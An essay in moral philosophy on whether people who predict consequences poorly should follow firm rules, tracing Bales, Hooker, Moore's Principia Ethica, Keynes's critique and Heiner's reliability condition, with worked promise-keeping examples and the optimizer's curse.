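# When someone who predicts consequences badly should follow rules instead of judging each act by its results

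## Judging acts by their results, and where rules come in

Consequentialism is the view that only results count in judging an act, a rule or a motive. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Utilitarians judge results by the well-being gained and lost, counting everyone's equally. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would produce more well-being. Anyone who wants to do the right thing by this standard has to know or guess how several courses of action would turn out for everyone they affect, and people are often bad at this. Many consequentialists have concluded that people should mostly follow familiar rules, such as the rule against breaking promises, instead of trying to work out the results of each act. It is harder to say how bad a person's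 predictions must be before this is good advice.

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house at noon. On the way he passes a stranger whose car has broken down and who will miss a job interview unless somebody gets it started. Stopping means breaking the promise. On the classic utilitarian view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains it, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people, and the fact of having promised adds nothing. An act utilitarian would therefore say the man should stop if stopping does even slightly more good. W. D. Ross thought this gave promises too little weight. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) quotes his example, in which keeping a promise would bring one person 1,000 units of good and some other act would bring someone else 1,001. Act utilitarianism favours the second act, but Ross held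 that only a much bigger gap could justify breaking one's word. He was objecting to the theory's values, but his example also shows a practical difficulty, because nobody can measure a difference of one part in a thousand between two futures.

The man does not know whether the car will start, and consequentialists disagree about whether his ignorance affects what he ought to do. Some say the right act is the one with the best actual results, and others say it is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a calculation whose figures can be applied here. Suppose keeping the promise has a value of 0, while stopping has a 40 per cent chance of a gain of 5 (the car starts and the stranger gets to the interview) and a 60 per cent chance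 of a loss of 3 (it doesn't, and the friend has waited for nothing). The expected value of stopping is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2, slightly better than driving on. If he stops and the car doesn't start, he did the right thing by the expected standard and the wrong thing by the actual one. A small error in his estimate can also change the answer. Stopping has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent, so if he estimates 40 per cent when the true chance is 37, he will wrongly conclude that he should stop.

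The two standards disagree more sharply in a medical case that Feldman (2006) takes from Frank Jackson in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. A doctor has three drugs for a sick patient. Drug B will certainly cure him but with some unpleasant side effects, an outcome worth 75. Of drugs A and C, one would cure him completely (worth 100) and the other would kill him (−100), and she cannot tell which is which. By the actual standard, she ought to prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure, so she knows that B is the wrong choice. By the expected standard, she ought to prescribe B, because its expected value is 75 and that of A or C is 0. Hooker regards it as unsettled which standard determines whether an act is right, but for someone who still has to decide what to do, expected value matters more.

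Expected value is hard to work out. In Feldman's procedure, one lists the alternatives and every possible outcome of each, assigns each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the products for each alternative, and compares the totals. The doctor cannot finish even the list of alternatives. Feldman found a website with at least 24,000 drugs available on prescription in the United States, and once doses and combinations are included, she has millions of options, each with thousands of possible outcomes. Turning to expected value to make the theory usable therefore adds work, because she has to know everything each act might lead to and how likely each outcome is, instead of only what the act would lead to.

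### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that complaints of this kind confuse a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes right acts right, with a decision procedure, which is an account of how a person should choose.

There were good objections to calculating the consequences of each act before doing it. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, a Polish version of Bales (1973), discusses them in some detail. A man who has promised to do something at once breaks his promise if he first stops to compare the benefits of keeping and breaking it. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent act utilitarian should first calculate whether to calculate, and before that whether to make that calculation, in an endless regress. The act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart answered that people can use rules of thumb when time is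 short. Critics replied that people would still have to decide each time whether to trust the rule or examine the case, which would start the regress again.

Bales answers that all of this counts against one decision procedure, estimating and comparing the likely results of every alternative, and not against the criterion. Someone can accept that the right act is the one with the best results without having to look for it that way. Similarly, a person in a burning building who stopped to calculate his mass before jumping would die in the fire, but this doesn't make Newton's laws useless for dealing with the world.

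Bales admits that he has no sure method for the man at the roadside to use in deciding. He lists a few candidates: leave it to chance, always follow the rules, play a game of patience, or ask a fortune-teller. His serious advice is to look at which ways of deciding have turned out well in similar situations. The act-utilitarian criterion supplies the standard for grading them. If people who keep their promises without calculating bring about more well-being than people who calculate, an act utilitarian has an act-utilitarian reason to recommend the rule. Toby Ord's dissertation, *Consequentialism and Decision Procedures* (2005), describes the resulting position: a person should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, which need not involve calculating.

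Bales is less careful about how to do the grading. He suggests that rules succeed if accepting them increases the number of right acts. Hooker gives an example that shows the problem with counting right acts. Suppose two procedures each lead to 1,000 acts. The first yields 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters. The second yields 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best, so none is right by the act utilitarian's criterion. If each shortfall loses one unit of value, the second procedure has better results overall whenever the average disaster loses more than 100 units, even though it never picks the best option.

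Some people doubt that a criterion is worth having if people cannot apply it. *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures* (Frazier, 1994, in *Utilitas*) sets out the standard objection that act utilitarian theories are worthless as decision procedures because they do not help a person who has to choose. Bales's standard reply is that if the theory is only an account of what makes acts right, its uselessness for choosing is no objection to it. Frazier finds this reply somewhat unappealing but effective.

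Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, objects to judging acts by their actual results. Suppose I am about to spend my money on a cinema ticket when I could buy a lottery ticket instead. Ten thousand lottery tickets are left, and buyers may ask for any number they like. I could ask for number 4711, which will in fact win a million dollars that I could give to Oxfam. By the criterion of actual results, I ought to buy that ticket, and going to the cinema is wrong. Bergström thinks this is absurd, because a duty that nobody could discover cannot guide anyone. He argues that "ought" implies "can" and that "can" implies "knows how". According to *Option Ranges*, a person has indefinitely many alternatives at any moment, so no one can ever know, even looking back, that an act was the best of them, and act consequentialism therefore supplies neither a usable criterion nor a usable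 procedure.

If the criterion is expected results, part of Bergström's case fails, because every unsold ticket then has the same expected result for the buyer, who no longer has the strange duty to ask for 4711. Bales can reply to the rest that comparing two ways of deciding does not require anyone to identify the best act in any single case. A hospital can find that one routine for sorting emergency patients saves more lives than another without knowing the ideal treatment for any one patient. I think this mostly succeeds as a defence of the distinction, but it requires someone to be able to tell, at least roughly, how well each procedure turns out.

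### Three jobs for a rule

Mill had given the practical half of Bales's answer a century earlier, in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics complained that nobody can work out the results of every act. Mill replied, in words Eggleston quotes, that people "have been learning by experience the tendencies of actions" for as long as the species has existed. Ordinary rules against lying, stealing and promise-breaking sum up what they have learned. Mill called these rules secondary principles, with utility as the first principle. Eggleston objects that knowing tendencies is not enough, because act utilitarianism judges an act by all its effects, however untypical. Experience shows how keeping promises usually turns out, but the man at the roadside wants to know how keeping this one would turn out. If the rule conflicts with his own estimate, what he should do depends on what sort of rule he has.

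The man may have a rule of thumb, which saves effort and which he drops whenever the case seems to call for something else. Smart treated rules this way, and in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* he suspected people who put a rule ahead of preventing misery of "rule worship". The man follows his rule and drives on if he has no time to think, but if he does think and calculates that stopping is better by 0.2, he stops.

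A firm rule is one he follows even when breaking it seems better in the case at hand. He gets 0.2 and still drives on. Eggleston contrasts this with a shopper who chooses tomatoes by colour and firmness but cares only about taste, whereas a person with firm rules values honesty and promise-keeping for their own sakes and feels guilty at the thought of setting them aside. A firm rule can still be overridden. Hooker's list includes a rule about preventing disasters that takes priority over the others, though G. E. Moore held that some rules should never be broken.

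Finally, a rule can be part of what makes an act right. Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. George Berkeley gave an early version in 1712, which Hooker quotes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. Berkeley held that people should act on rules chosen for the good of mankind.

Another of Hooker's examples shows the difference between following a firm rule as an act utilitarian and being a rule consequentialist. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw, and the truth will annoy her and strain your relationship. Suppose you can work out on the spot that lying would have better results. An act utilitarian with a firm rule against lying tells the truth, but by the act utilitarian's own criterion that is wrong. For a rule consequentialist, telling the truth is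 right. Hooker, who defends rule consequentialism, thinks it is a problem that the act utilitarian follows the rule and yet must judge doing so wrong. An act utilitarian can reply that this can happen with any policy, since even the best policy to have can give a worse result in a particular case.

The argument that a bad predictor should follow rules supports firm rules, not rules of thumb. Someone using a rule of thumb has to decide when to drop it, and a bad predictor would make that decision with the same unreliable judgement. The argument doesn't depend on rule consequentialism, which selects rules by what would happen if everybody accepted them. As Hooker points out, under act consequentialism each person should use whichever procedure would have the best results if that person adopted it, so the right procedure may be different for a good forecaster and a poor one.

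### Hooker's case against calculating each time

Hooker gives the fullest list of reasons for not deciding case by case, and they do not all support the same kind of rule.

The first is missing information. People may not know all their alternatives, the possible results of each, or how good or likely those results would be. Finding out takes time, sometimes more than the answer is worth. Hooker imagines someone who spends months choosing between two cheap bicycles and meanwhile loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking. People also miscalculate, particularly in a hurry. These are good reasons to have a rule, but a rule of thumb would mostly be enough. If the man at the roadside had a free hour and a mechanic's opinion, ignorance and haste would no longer be reasons for him to ignore his own estimate.

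More time to think may not correct bias. People underestimate how much harm their own plans will do to others and how likely that harm is. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker remarks that most people believe the party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country. When their interests favour rival parties, they cannot all be right, yet presumably each of them feels impartial. A rule of thumb does little to help a biased person, because he will think an exception is justified when it suits him. A firm rule works better, provided that his bias would lead him to do more harm than good by breaking it.

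Rules also help people trust one another. If everyone knew that others would steal, lie or break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, Hooker argues, people would put much of their effort into protecting themselves and their property, and would hardly cooperate over time. Someone who knows that a friend will skip helping her move if he finds something more useful to do will hire a van instead. Firm rules might be worth having even among people who predict consequences well, because, according to an old argument Hooker reports, even a society of rigorous and conscientious act consequentialists would give its members too little assurance about how others will behave. This reason for rules depends on other people knowing or being able to guess how a person makes decisions, and it is weakest where a broken promise would never be discovered.

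## Moore's argument that a useful rule should never be broken

Hooker's reasons for firm rules still allow a person to break one to prevent a disaster. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore was stricter. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that people should never break a useful rule that most people around them keep, even though he was sure that breaking it would sometimes have better results.

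Moore gave rules no authority of their own. He defined a duty as the act that will "cause more good to exist in the Universe than any possible alternative", and he held that the end always justifies the means. Unlike a typical utilitarian, he thought friendship and the enjoyment of beauty far more valuable than mere pleasure, but he agreed that only results make an act right. His advice about rules is therefore a decision procedure and not a criterion of rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that Mill and Sidgwick had already combined a consequentialist criterion with advice to follow rules. It calls Moore's version "very conservative" because he wanted people to keep the rules even when they had apparently compelling evidence for breaking them.

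### From "usually" to "never"

The argument takes up one long paragraph of section 99. Its steps are these:

1. No kind of act has better results than its alternative in every case, so even a useful rule has exceptions, cases in which breaking it would do more good.
2. Keeping the rule has better results in a large majority of cases, so in any particular case it is probably wrong to break it.
3. People know very little about what effects an act will have in a particular case, or how good or bad those effects would be.
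4. When someone asks whether to break a rule, he usually wants something that breaking it would bring, and the wish biases his judgement.
5. His judgement that he has found an exception is therefore less likely to be right than the general presumption in favour of the rule.
6. So nobody can know which cases are the exceptions, and nobody should ever break the rule.

Moore was sure that breaking a useful rule would sometimes be right, but he thought "we can never know which those cases are". These claims are consistent, just as a teacher can know that two pupils in a class of thirty copied their essays without knowing which two.

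Earlier in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore explains why he expects every rule to have exceptions. An engineer can say that a bridge built in a certain way will probably carry a certain load, but he can't be certain that the builders followed the plan or that no accident will weaken the bridge. A moral rule is a similar but less reliable forecast, because people know less about what causes the things that matter most in life and easily misjudge what those things are worth. Moore would not even say that murder always has worse results than the alternative.

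Moore also had to show that keeping a given rule is best in most cases, and he thought this possible for only a few rules. He defended the rules against murder, theft and promise-breaking much as Hooker does, arguing that they spare people worry and effort and make cooperation possible. His list also includes industry and temperance. He thought these rules would be useful in any known society. He also thought people could agree on them without first agreeing on what is good in itself, because nobody can have much of anything good without a civilised society. He didn't extend this defence to the rules of chastity. Their defenders usually assume that people feel jealousy in marriage and that fathers love their children, but Moore could imagine a civilised society without these feelings.

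For the same reason, Moore accepted as advice the maxim that the end never justifies the means, though he thought it was false as an account of what makes acts right. On his view, someone should keep a useful rule even if they can see no good coming from keeping it and seem to see some coming from breaking it.

### The harm done by a justified breach

Moore also had an argument that would apply even to someone who could recognise an exception. Suppose the man who promised to help his friend move house stops for the stranger, the car starts, and stopping really was better. Moore thought that people who heard about it would pay little attention to what made the case unusual. They would notice that he broke a promise, and some would break their own with less excuse. The man himself, having once approved of breaking a promise, would find it easier to approve of it again when the stranger's errand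 mattered less.

Moore thought it right to punish someone even if his breach of a rule had done more good than harm and his example was unlikely to be dangerous. He argued that penalties influence people more than examples do, and that waiving a penalty would encourage breaches with no such justification. Punishing is a separate act with its own results, so a consequentialist can consistently hold that a man acted rightly and that a court should fine him. The harm done by the penalty is also one of the results of the breach, so it counts against breaking the rule.

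These harms from breaking a rule are real, but a large enough benefit can outweigh them. If the stranger were having a heart attack, saving him would matter more than a few extra broken promises among the man's acquaintances. Moore said that an example does harm only so far as it has influence. If nobody hears of the breach, only the effect on the man's own habits remains, and Moore offered no evidence of how large that is. Someone who tells a convenient lie and gets away with it will probably lie more readily afterwards, but someone who misses lunch with a friend to take an injured child to hospital seems less likely to become unreliable.

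### Unpopular rules, bad customs and doubtful cases

Moore's "never" applies only to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. Moralists often recommend rules that hardly anyone follows, and Moore doubted that they could show such rules to be useful. Some require a temperament that few people have and the rest can't acquire by trying. Some would do good only if human nature were different, and others depend on conditions that it would be just as easy, and better, to change.

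Moore thought that the good a rule would do if everyone followed it gave one person no reason to follow it when others didn't. For example, someone who queues at a counter where everybody else pushes may never get served. So Moore was not a rule consequentialist, although he was stricter about rules than many rule consequentialists.

Moore was more hesitant about bad customs. In a society where certain kinds of theft are normal, he doubted that one person would do any good by abstaining, and he thought there was a strong presumption in favour of following an existing custom, even a bad one. But he would not say that people should always conform. Someone who breaks a bad custom knows at least that a different rule would be better if people generally kept it, and it would be a further benefit if others copied him. Moore thought such clear cases were very rare.

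This lets a person who wants to break a useful rule get round the prohibition by persuading himself that the rule is only a bad custom. Ignorance and desire can mislead him about that as easily as about whether he has found an exception. Moore could reply that it is much easier to see that a society needs promise-keeping than to see whether one promise is worth keeping. That is a fair answer for the few rules he listed, but it helps less with customs that reformers and traditionalists argue about.

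Most decisions fall outside these categories. Moore believed that people could conclusively prove a rule useful in only a very few cases. In section 100, he argued that in the remaining cases, people in doubt should directly consider how good or bad the effects of each option would be, instead of following rules whose benefits they cannot see in their own case. He also rejected the assumption that everyone should have the same virtues. He thought a society might do well to divide virtues among people with different abilities, as it already divides work.

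Moore tells people that they are too ignorant to break some rules but should work out the effects for themselves in other cases, because the rules differ in how much support they have. The general case for the rule against murder is strong, and a person's hunch is a weak reason to break it. For most other proposed rules, Moore thought one could find equally good arguments on both sides, so even a poor forecaster has nothing better to rely on than his own judgement.

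Moore tried to make the forecasting easier. He advised people to prefer a smaller good that they care about to a greater one that they can't appreciate, to aim mostly at goods for themselves and those close to them, and to prefer goods in the near future to distant ones, because they are more likely to get what they aim at. He concluded that egoism is "undoubtedly superior to Altruism as a doctrine of means", though he was not saying that other people's good matters less.

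### Does the conclusion follow?

If a rule is best in nearly all cases, a person needs good evidence that his case is an exception, but he may sometimes have it. Most people who go to a doctor with a cough don't have pneumonia, so she should begin by doubting that a patient has it and want stronger evidence than she would if pneumonia were common. An X-ray may supply that evidence. To show that a useful rule should never be broken, Moore has to show that the evidence for an exception is always too weak. He argues that people know little about effects and values and that their wishes bias them, but this ignorance and bias vary in degree between people and between cases.

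Moore compares the chance that keeping the rule is best in the present case with the chance that a person will judge correctly that it is not. But the person needs to know how often he is right when he thinks he has found an exception. Someone who rarely thinks he has found one, and then only on overwhelming evidence, may have few false alarms (cases he wrongly judges to be exceptions) even though real exceptions are rare. One can calculate how accurate he has to be.

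People keep most promises without thinking of breaking them, so the cases in which they do consider it are also unusual. Moore saw that people tend to consider breaking a rule because they want something, which makes them more likely to see an exception where there is none. But they also consider it because something out of the ordinary has happened, such as a car breaking down, which makes a real exception more likely. A rule that does very well over all promises may therefore do less well over the few that people seriously think of breaking.

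People's wishes can also favour keeping the rule. A man who dislikes dealing with strangers has a motive for driving on and telling himself that he must keep his promise. Moore's point about bias gives him no reason to distrust the thought that he ought to stop, and if anything it gives him reason to distrust the thought that he ought to drive on.

Some cases are also much clearer than others. Suppose that instead of a stranded motorist the man passes a cyclist bleeding at the roadside, with nobody else around. He doesn't need to predict far ahead to judge that stopping is better than arriving on time to carry boxes. Taken literally, Moore's advice is to drive on. A defender might answer that the rule people practise is to keep promises except in emergencies, so a driver who stops isn't breaking it. This makes the advice much more acceptable, but the driver now has to decide whether he is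 facing an emergency, and he may be ignorant or biased about that too. Moore also doesn't explain in section 99 what to do when keeping one useful rule means breaking another.

Moore also counts cases without considering how much is at stake in each. It can make sense to insure a house even though most houses never burn down. Similarly, following a rule might be slightly better than breaking it in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and lead to catastrophe in the other one. Someone who breaks the rule whenever he suspects that following it would be catastrophic may usually be wrong and still do more good than someone who never breaks it.

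Moore could have seen this from his own section 100, where he says that people should prefer a smaller good to a greater one if it is so much more likely that the difference in probability outweighs the difference in value. Weighing rules in the same way sometimes strengthens the case for keeping them. If people who wrongly break a rule against killing end others' lives, and people who wrongly keep it seldom do much harm, then even someone who is usually right about exceptions should keep the rule.

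Moore's premises support a strong presumption in favour of following useful rules, but not his conclusion that such rules should never be broken. A person should break one only on very good evidence or when a great deal is at stake.

### Keynes and the right to judge each case

John Maynard Keynes, the future economist, was a student at Cambridge when *Principia Ethica* came out in October 1903. The following January he read a paper on it to the Apostles, a student discussion society that Moore then strongly influenced, and gave the paper the same title as Moore's chapter on conduct. Robert Skidelsky, who printed an extract in *The Essential Keynes*, explains that Keynes thought Moore used "probability" to mean a frequency, the number of times something happens out of the times it might happen. Nobody has such figures for the effects of acts over time, and on Keynes's reading this was why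 Moore told people to follow accepted rules. Keynes agreed that nobody has the figures but argued that people don't need them, because they can call an act probably right on the evidence they have, even if they know nothing about its distant effects.

He later developed this into a general theory in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which held that calling a statement probable means nothing unless one specifies the knowledge it is relative to. This directly challenges Moore's step from "most cases" to "this case", because the rule's good record can be only part of a person's evidence about a particular act. If the man at the roadside knows only that he made a promise, it is probably best to drive on. If he also knows that five other people have turned up to carry boxes, and that the stranded driver is a surgeon on her way to an operation, driving on may not be best.

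Keynes's theory does not answer Moore's worry about bias, because it concerns what it is rational to believe on given evidence, and Moore was also worried about what people with something to gain will in fact believe. Hirai (2002), in *A Treatise on Probability and "My Early Beliefs"*, argues that the young Keynes firmly believed in human rationality, and finds this belief both in the *Treatise* and in Keynes's later account of his youth.

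Keynes gave that account in *My Early Beliefs*, a memoir he read to a group of friends in 1938. He recalled that Moore's young admirers made a kind of religion of Moore's views on love, beauty and truth, and discarded his morals. They "took not the slightest notice" of one chapter, presumably the one about conduct, though Keynes's 1904 paper shows that this was not quite true of him. "We entirely repudiated a personal liability on us to obey general rules," he wrote in the memoir. They claimed the right to judge every case on its merits, and "the wisdom, experience and self-control to do so ...". Moore had denied that anyone could reliably do this where a useful rule applied.

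At fifty-five, Keynes thought this confidence had rested on a "disastrously mistaken" view of human nature. He and his friends had believed that people were already rational and decent enough to do without traditional standards and inflexible rules. They had not understood that civilisation was "a thin and precarious crust", which only rules and conventions kept in place. Yet he wrote, "I remain, and always will remain, an immoralist," meaning someone who recognises no obligation to conform.

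A memoir written so long afterwards is weak evidence of how well these people judged particular cases, and Keynes wrote it partly to defend his circle against D. H. Lawrence's charge of frivolity. But his later view is consistent with his early criticism of Moore, because evidence can sometimes reveal an exception even if most people will misread it.

Keynes added that he and his friends had lacked respect for custom and reverence "for everything and everyone". The website Wittgenstein's Logic of Language reports that Moore wrote in the margin of his copy that the two were "utterly different". In 1903 Moore had defended following rules but had not asked anyone to revere them.

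In the same memoir, Keynes wrote that the large part probability played in Moore's theory of right conduct was an important reason he had spent all his leisure for many years studying the subject. Bateman, in *G. E. Moore and J. M. Keynes* (1988), says that Keynes in turn helped change Moore's mind about rules. On Bateman's account, Moore held in his *Ethics* of 1912 that individuals are always justified in judging a case for themselves and have no obligation to follow general rules, which was the opposite of what he had said nine years earlier.

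Bateman calls this a switch from rule utilitarianism to act utilitarianism. The labels don't fit well, because in 1903 Moore already judged acts by their own results and accepted that useful rules have exceptions. If Bateman is right that Moore changed his mind, Moore gave up the claim that nobody should ever act on the belief that he has found an exception.

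## How accurate judgement must be before it beats a rule

Moore's advice never to break a rule stops being good once a person can judge exceptions accurately enough. The accuracy they need depends on how rare exceptions are and how much there is to gain or lose. The economist Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), found a condition that combines accuracy, rarity, and the possible gains and losses.

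Heiner wanted to explain why people's economic behaviour is so regular. Someone who always picked the best available action, as economists usually assumed people do, would respond to every small change in circumstances and be hard to predict. Heiner argued that real people often can't tell when an unusual action would benefit them, so they do better to give it up altogether, even though it would sometimes help. This makes them predictable. Breaking a promise can be such an action, and someone with a firm rule against it has given it up.

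### The reliability condition

Take all the occasions on which a woman considers breaking a promise. Five quantities matter:

- *q* is the share of these cases that are exceptions.
- *r* is the chance that she breaks the promise when the case is an exception.
- *w* is the chance that she breaks it when the case is not an exception, which is a false alarm.
- *g* is the gain from a justified breach, compared with keeping the promise.
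- *l* is the loss from an unjustified breach, compared with keeping the promise.

Now compare her with someone who always keeps promises. Whenever she keeps hers, the two get the same result. This includes the exceptions she fails to notice, because the other person keeps those promises too. Only her breaches make a difference. In an average case, justified breaches gain her *q* × *r* × *g*, and unjustified ones lose her (1 − *q*) × *w* × *l*. Acting on her judgement is therefore better than always keeping the rule if

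*q* × *r* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *w* × *l*.

Dividing both sides by *q* × *w* × *g* gives the reliability condition:

*r*/*w* > (*l*/*g*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the same derivation and gives Heiner's names for the two sides. The left side, the reliability ratio, measures how well a person tells exceptions from ordinary cases. The right side, the tolerance limit, is the lowest reliability ratio at which it is worth trying to pick out exceptions.

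Someone who can't tell the difference breaks promises equally often in both kinds of case, so her ratio is 1. The tolerance limit is above 1 whenever always keeping the rule has better results than always breaking it. For any such rule, a person must therefore do better than chance, and usually much better, before she should trust her judgement. If gains and losses are equal, she needs a ratio above 9 when one case in ten is an exception, above 49 when one in fifty is, and above 999 when one in a thousand is. Araki (1990), in *意思決定の信頼性* (*Reliability of Decision Making*), points out that the limit rises without bound as the right occasions for an action become rarer. Anyone who sometimes takes the action on the wrong occasion will eventually do better to give it up, unless the gain from using it correctly also rises.

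### A thousand promises

Suppose a woman considers breaking a promise 1,000 times, and 2 per cent of the cases are exceptions, where breaking it would have better results. That makes 20 exceptions and 980 ordinary cases. She spots 80 per cent of the exceptions but mistakes 10 per cent of the ordinary cases for exceptions, so she breaks 16 promises rightly and 98 wrongly. If each justified breach gains as much as each unjustified one loses, she would have done much better to keep every promise. Her reliability ratio is 80 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 8. It would have to exceed 49 for her judgement to beat the rule, because ordinary cases outnumber exceptions by 49 to 1.

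She judges fairly well, making the right choice in 898 of the 1,000 cases, but someone who keeps every promise without thinking gets 980 right.

If a justified breach gains ten times as much as an unjustified one loses, her 16 justified breaches gain 160 units and her 98 unjustified ones lose 98. She should then act on her judgement, even though only about one in seven of her breaches is justified.

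The result reverses again if wanting to get out of her promises raises her false-alarm rate to 30 per cent. She then makes 294 mistakes, which lose 294 units, and still gains only 160, so following the rule is better. This supports Moore's worry about bias, but only if the bias is roughly this large. With the larger gains, the two policies do equally well when her false-alarm rate is about 16 per cent.

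The condition also implies that she should act on a suspected exception if the chance that she is right is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). This threshold is one half when the gain and loss are equal, and one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, when the gain is ten times the loss. Her suspicions are correct 14 per cent of the time when she is unbiased and only 5 per cent of the time when she is biased.

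Besides always keeping the promise or breaking it whenever breaking seems better, she could break it only on very strong evidence. Suppose she then spots only half of the exceptions but mistakes just 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases for exceptions. Over 1,000 cases, she breaks 10 promises rightly and about 5 wrongly, which is better than either of the other policies if the stakes are equal. The table gives the net result of each policy over the 1,000 cases, counting the loss from one unjustified breach as 1.

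| Policy | Gain equal to loss | Gain 10 times loss | Gain 20 times loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it whenever that seems better | −82 | +62 | +222 |
| The same, with self-interested false alarms | −278 | −134 | +26 |
| Break it only on very strong evidence | +5 | +95 | +195 |

How strict she should be depends on the stakes. If a justified breach gains more than about 15 times what a mistake loses, she does better to break a promise on weaker evidence, because she forgoes a large gain whenever she misses an exception. If a mistake loses more than about twice what a justified breach gains, even the strict policy does worse than keeping every promise, and she would need still stronger evidence before breaking one.

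Moore's "never" therefore follows only if people cannot get evidence good enough for the stakes. If one case in fifty is an exception, and wrongly breaking the rule is as bad as wrongly following it, a sign of an exception is good enough when it appears more than 49 times as often in exceptions as in ordinary cases. The cyclist bleeding at the roadside is such a sign.

However, the strict policy's lead is small when the stakes are equal, and the figures leave out any harm that a breach does by weakening trust or setting a bad example. If each of the 15 or so breaches does about a third of a unit of such harm, the lead disappears. Moore and Hooker both thought this harm important. It counts against justified breaches as well as unjustified ones, so it lowers *g* and raises *l*.

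### Good evidence and bad readers

A person can also have excellent evidence and misuse it. Araki, following Heiner's later papers, works out how the reliability of a message combines with the reliability of the person who acts on it.

Suppose a sign appears in 90 per cent of exceptions and 1 per cent of ordinary cases, a ratio of 90. A man breaks his promise in 90 per cent of the cases where he sees the sign, but also in 10 per cent of the cases where he doesn't, because he is in a hurry or has talked himself into it. His chance of breaking the promise is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in an exception and 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108 in an ordinary case. His reliability ratio is therefore about 7.6, far below the 49 he needs.

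The combined ratio is never higher than the person's own ratio, which is 9 here, so better evidence would hardly help this man. If he stopped breaking promises when the sign is absent, his ratio would rise to 90, even if he still overlooked the sign one time in ten. The strict policy works only for someone who can ignore weaker reasons for breaking a promise, even when they seem convincing at the time.

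More information doesn't always help either. On Araki's account, Heiner thought that a message must be more complicated to describe the world more accurately, and that people misread more complicated messages more often. Up to a point the extra accuracy is worth the extra mistakes, but beyond it, a person who tries to take more into account decides less reliably.

### Asking first, and other ways out

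People often have more options than keeping a promise and breaking it. Langlois illustrates this with a game in which a player gets 3 points for matching another player's move and nothing for failing to match it. The player can also make a general-purpose move that always earns 2 points. Trying to match is worthwhile only if she succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. If the other player becomes too hard to predict, she should make the general-purpose move every time.

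She then behaves completely regularly, but she follows a different rule from the one that suited a predictable opponent. If the other player always made the same move, she could match it every time. She earns less than that with the general-purpose rule, but it works whatever the opponent does. The man who finds a stranded driver may have a similar option. He could call a taxi to take the stranger to her interview and then drive on to his friend's house. This may be less good than starting her car, but it doesn't depend on his skill as a mechanic.

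A person can also find out more before choosing. In a 1991 paper with Thomas Miceli, Langlois noted that the same mathematics covers someone who gives up something to learn which situation she is in. In the promise example with equal stakes, the woman suspects an exception 114 times and is right 16 times. If she could check each suspicion and always learn the truth, she would break only the 16 promises she ought to break. This would beat the strict policy as long as the burden of each check was less than about a tenth of the loss from a mistake. A phone call to the friend is often less trouble than that, and the friend may also release her from the promise.

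### Why the best-looking option disappoints

The reliability condition treats the gain from a justified breach as known, but people have to estimate it, and their estimates tend to be too high for the options they choose. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

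*Optimizer's curse*, a page for effective altruists, quotes the paper's simplest illustration. Three options are each worth zero. Someone estimates their values, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. He picks the option with the highest estimate, which he has probably overestimated. On average, he expects 0.85 more than he gets.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is truly better than the others, because it can then rank first without an error in its favour. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. A simulation error had produced their original figures of 0.22 and 0.05, so disappointment falls more slowly as the gap widens than they first reported.

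The optimizer's curse gets worse as someone considers more options. With 30 options, the overestimate reaches about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. This matters for promises because there are many ways to break one. The man who has promised to help his friend move could visit his mother, finish a report or go for a swim. If he compares enough alternatives that are no better than helping, one will probably look much better.

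Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any one bad alternative for something better than keeping his promise. If he considers 30 bad alternatives and his errors are independent, his false-alarm rate, the chance that he makes at least one such mistake, rises to 26 per cent. Someone who is always looking for a better use of his time will therefore wrongly break many more promises than someone who reconsiders only when he passes an accident, even if they judge each alternative equally well.

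Businesses have the same difficulty when they run randomised tests and launch whatever scores best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments chosen for launch often overstate their effects.

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with what one would have expected before making it. Suppose the true values of options of a certain kind are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors in estimating them are normal with variance 4. The estimates then have a variance of 5, and only a fifth of it comes from real differences between options. A person should therefore move only a fifth of the way from 0 towards his estimate, so he should expect an option he estimates at 10 to be worth 2.

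That is still more than 0, so if keeping the promise is worth 0, he should still break it. But if the rule is a good one, he should start by expecting a breach to be worth less than 0. Suppose breaches of this kind are worth −3 on average, and the two variances are the same as before. A fifth of the way from −3 to 10 is −0.4, so now he should keep the promise. He should break it only if his estimate is above 12.

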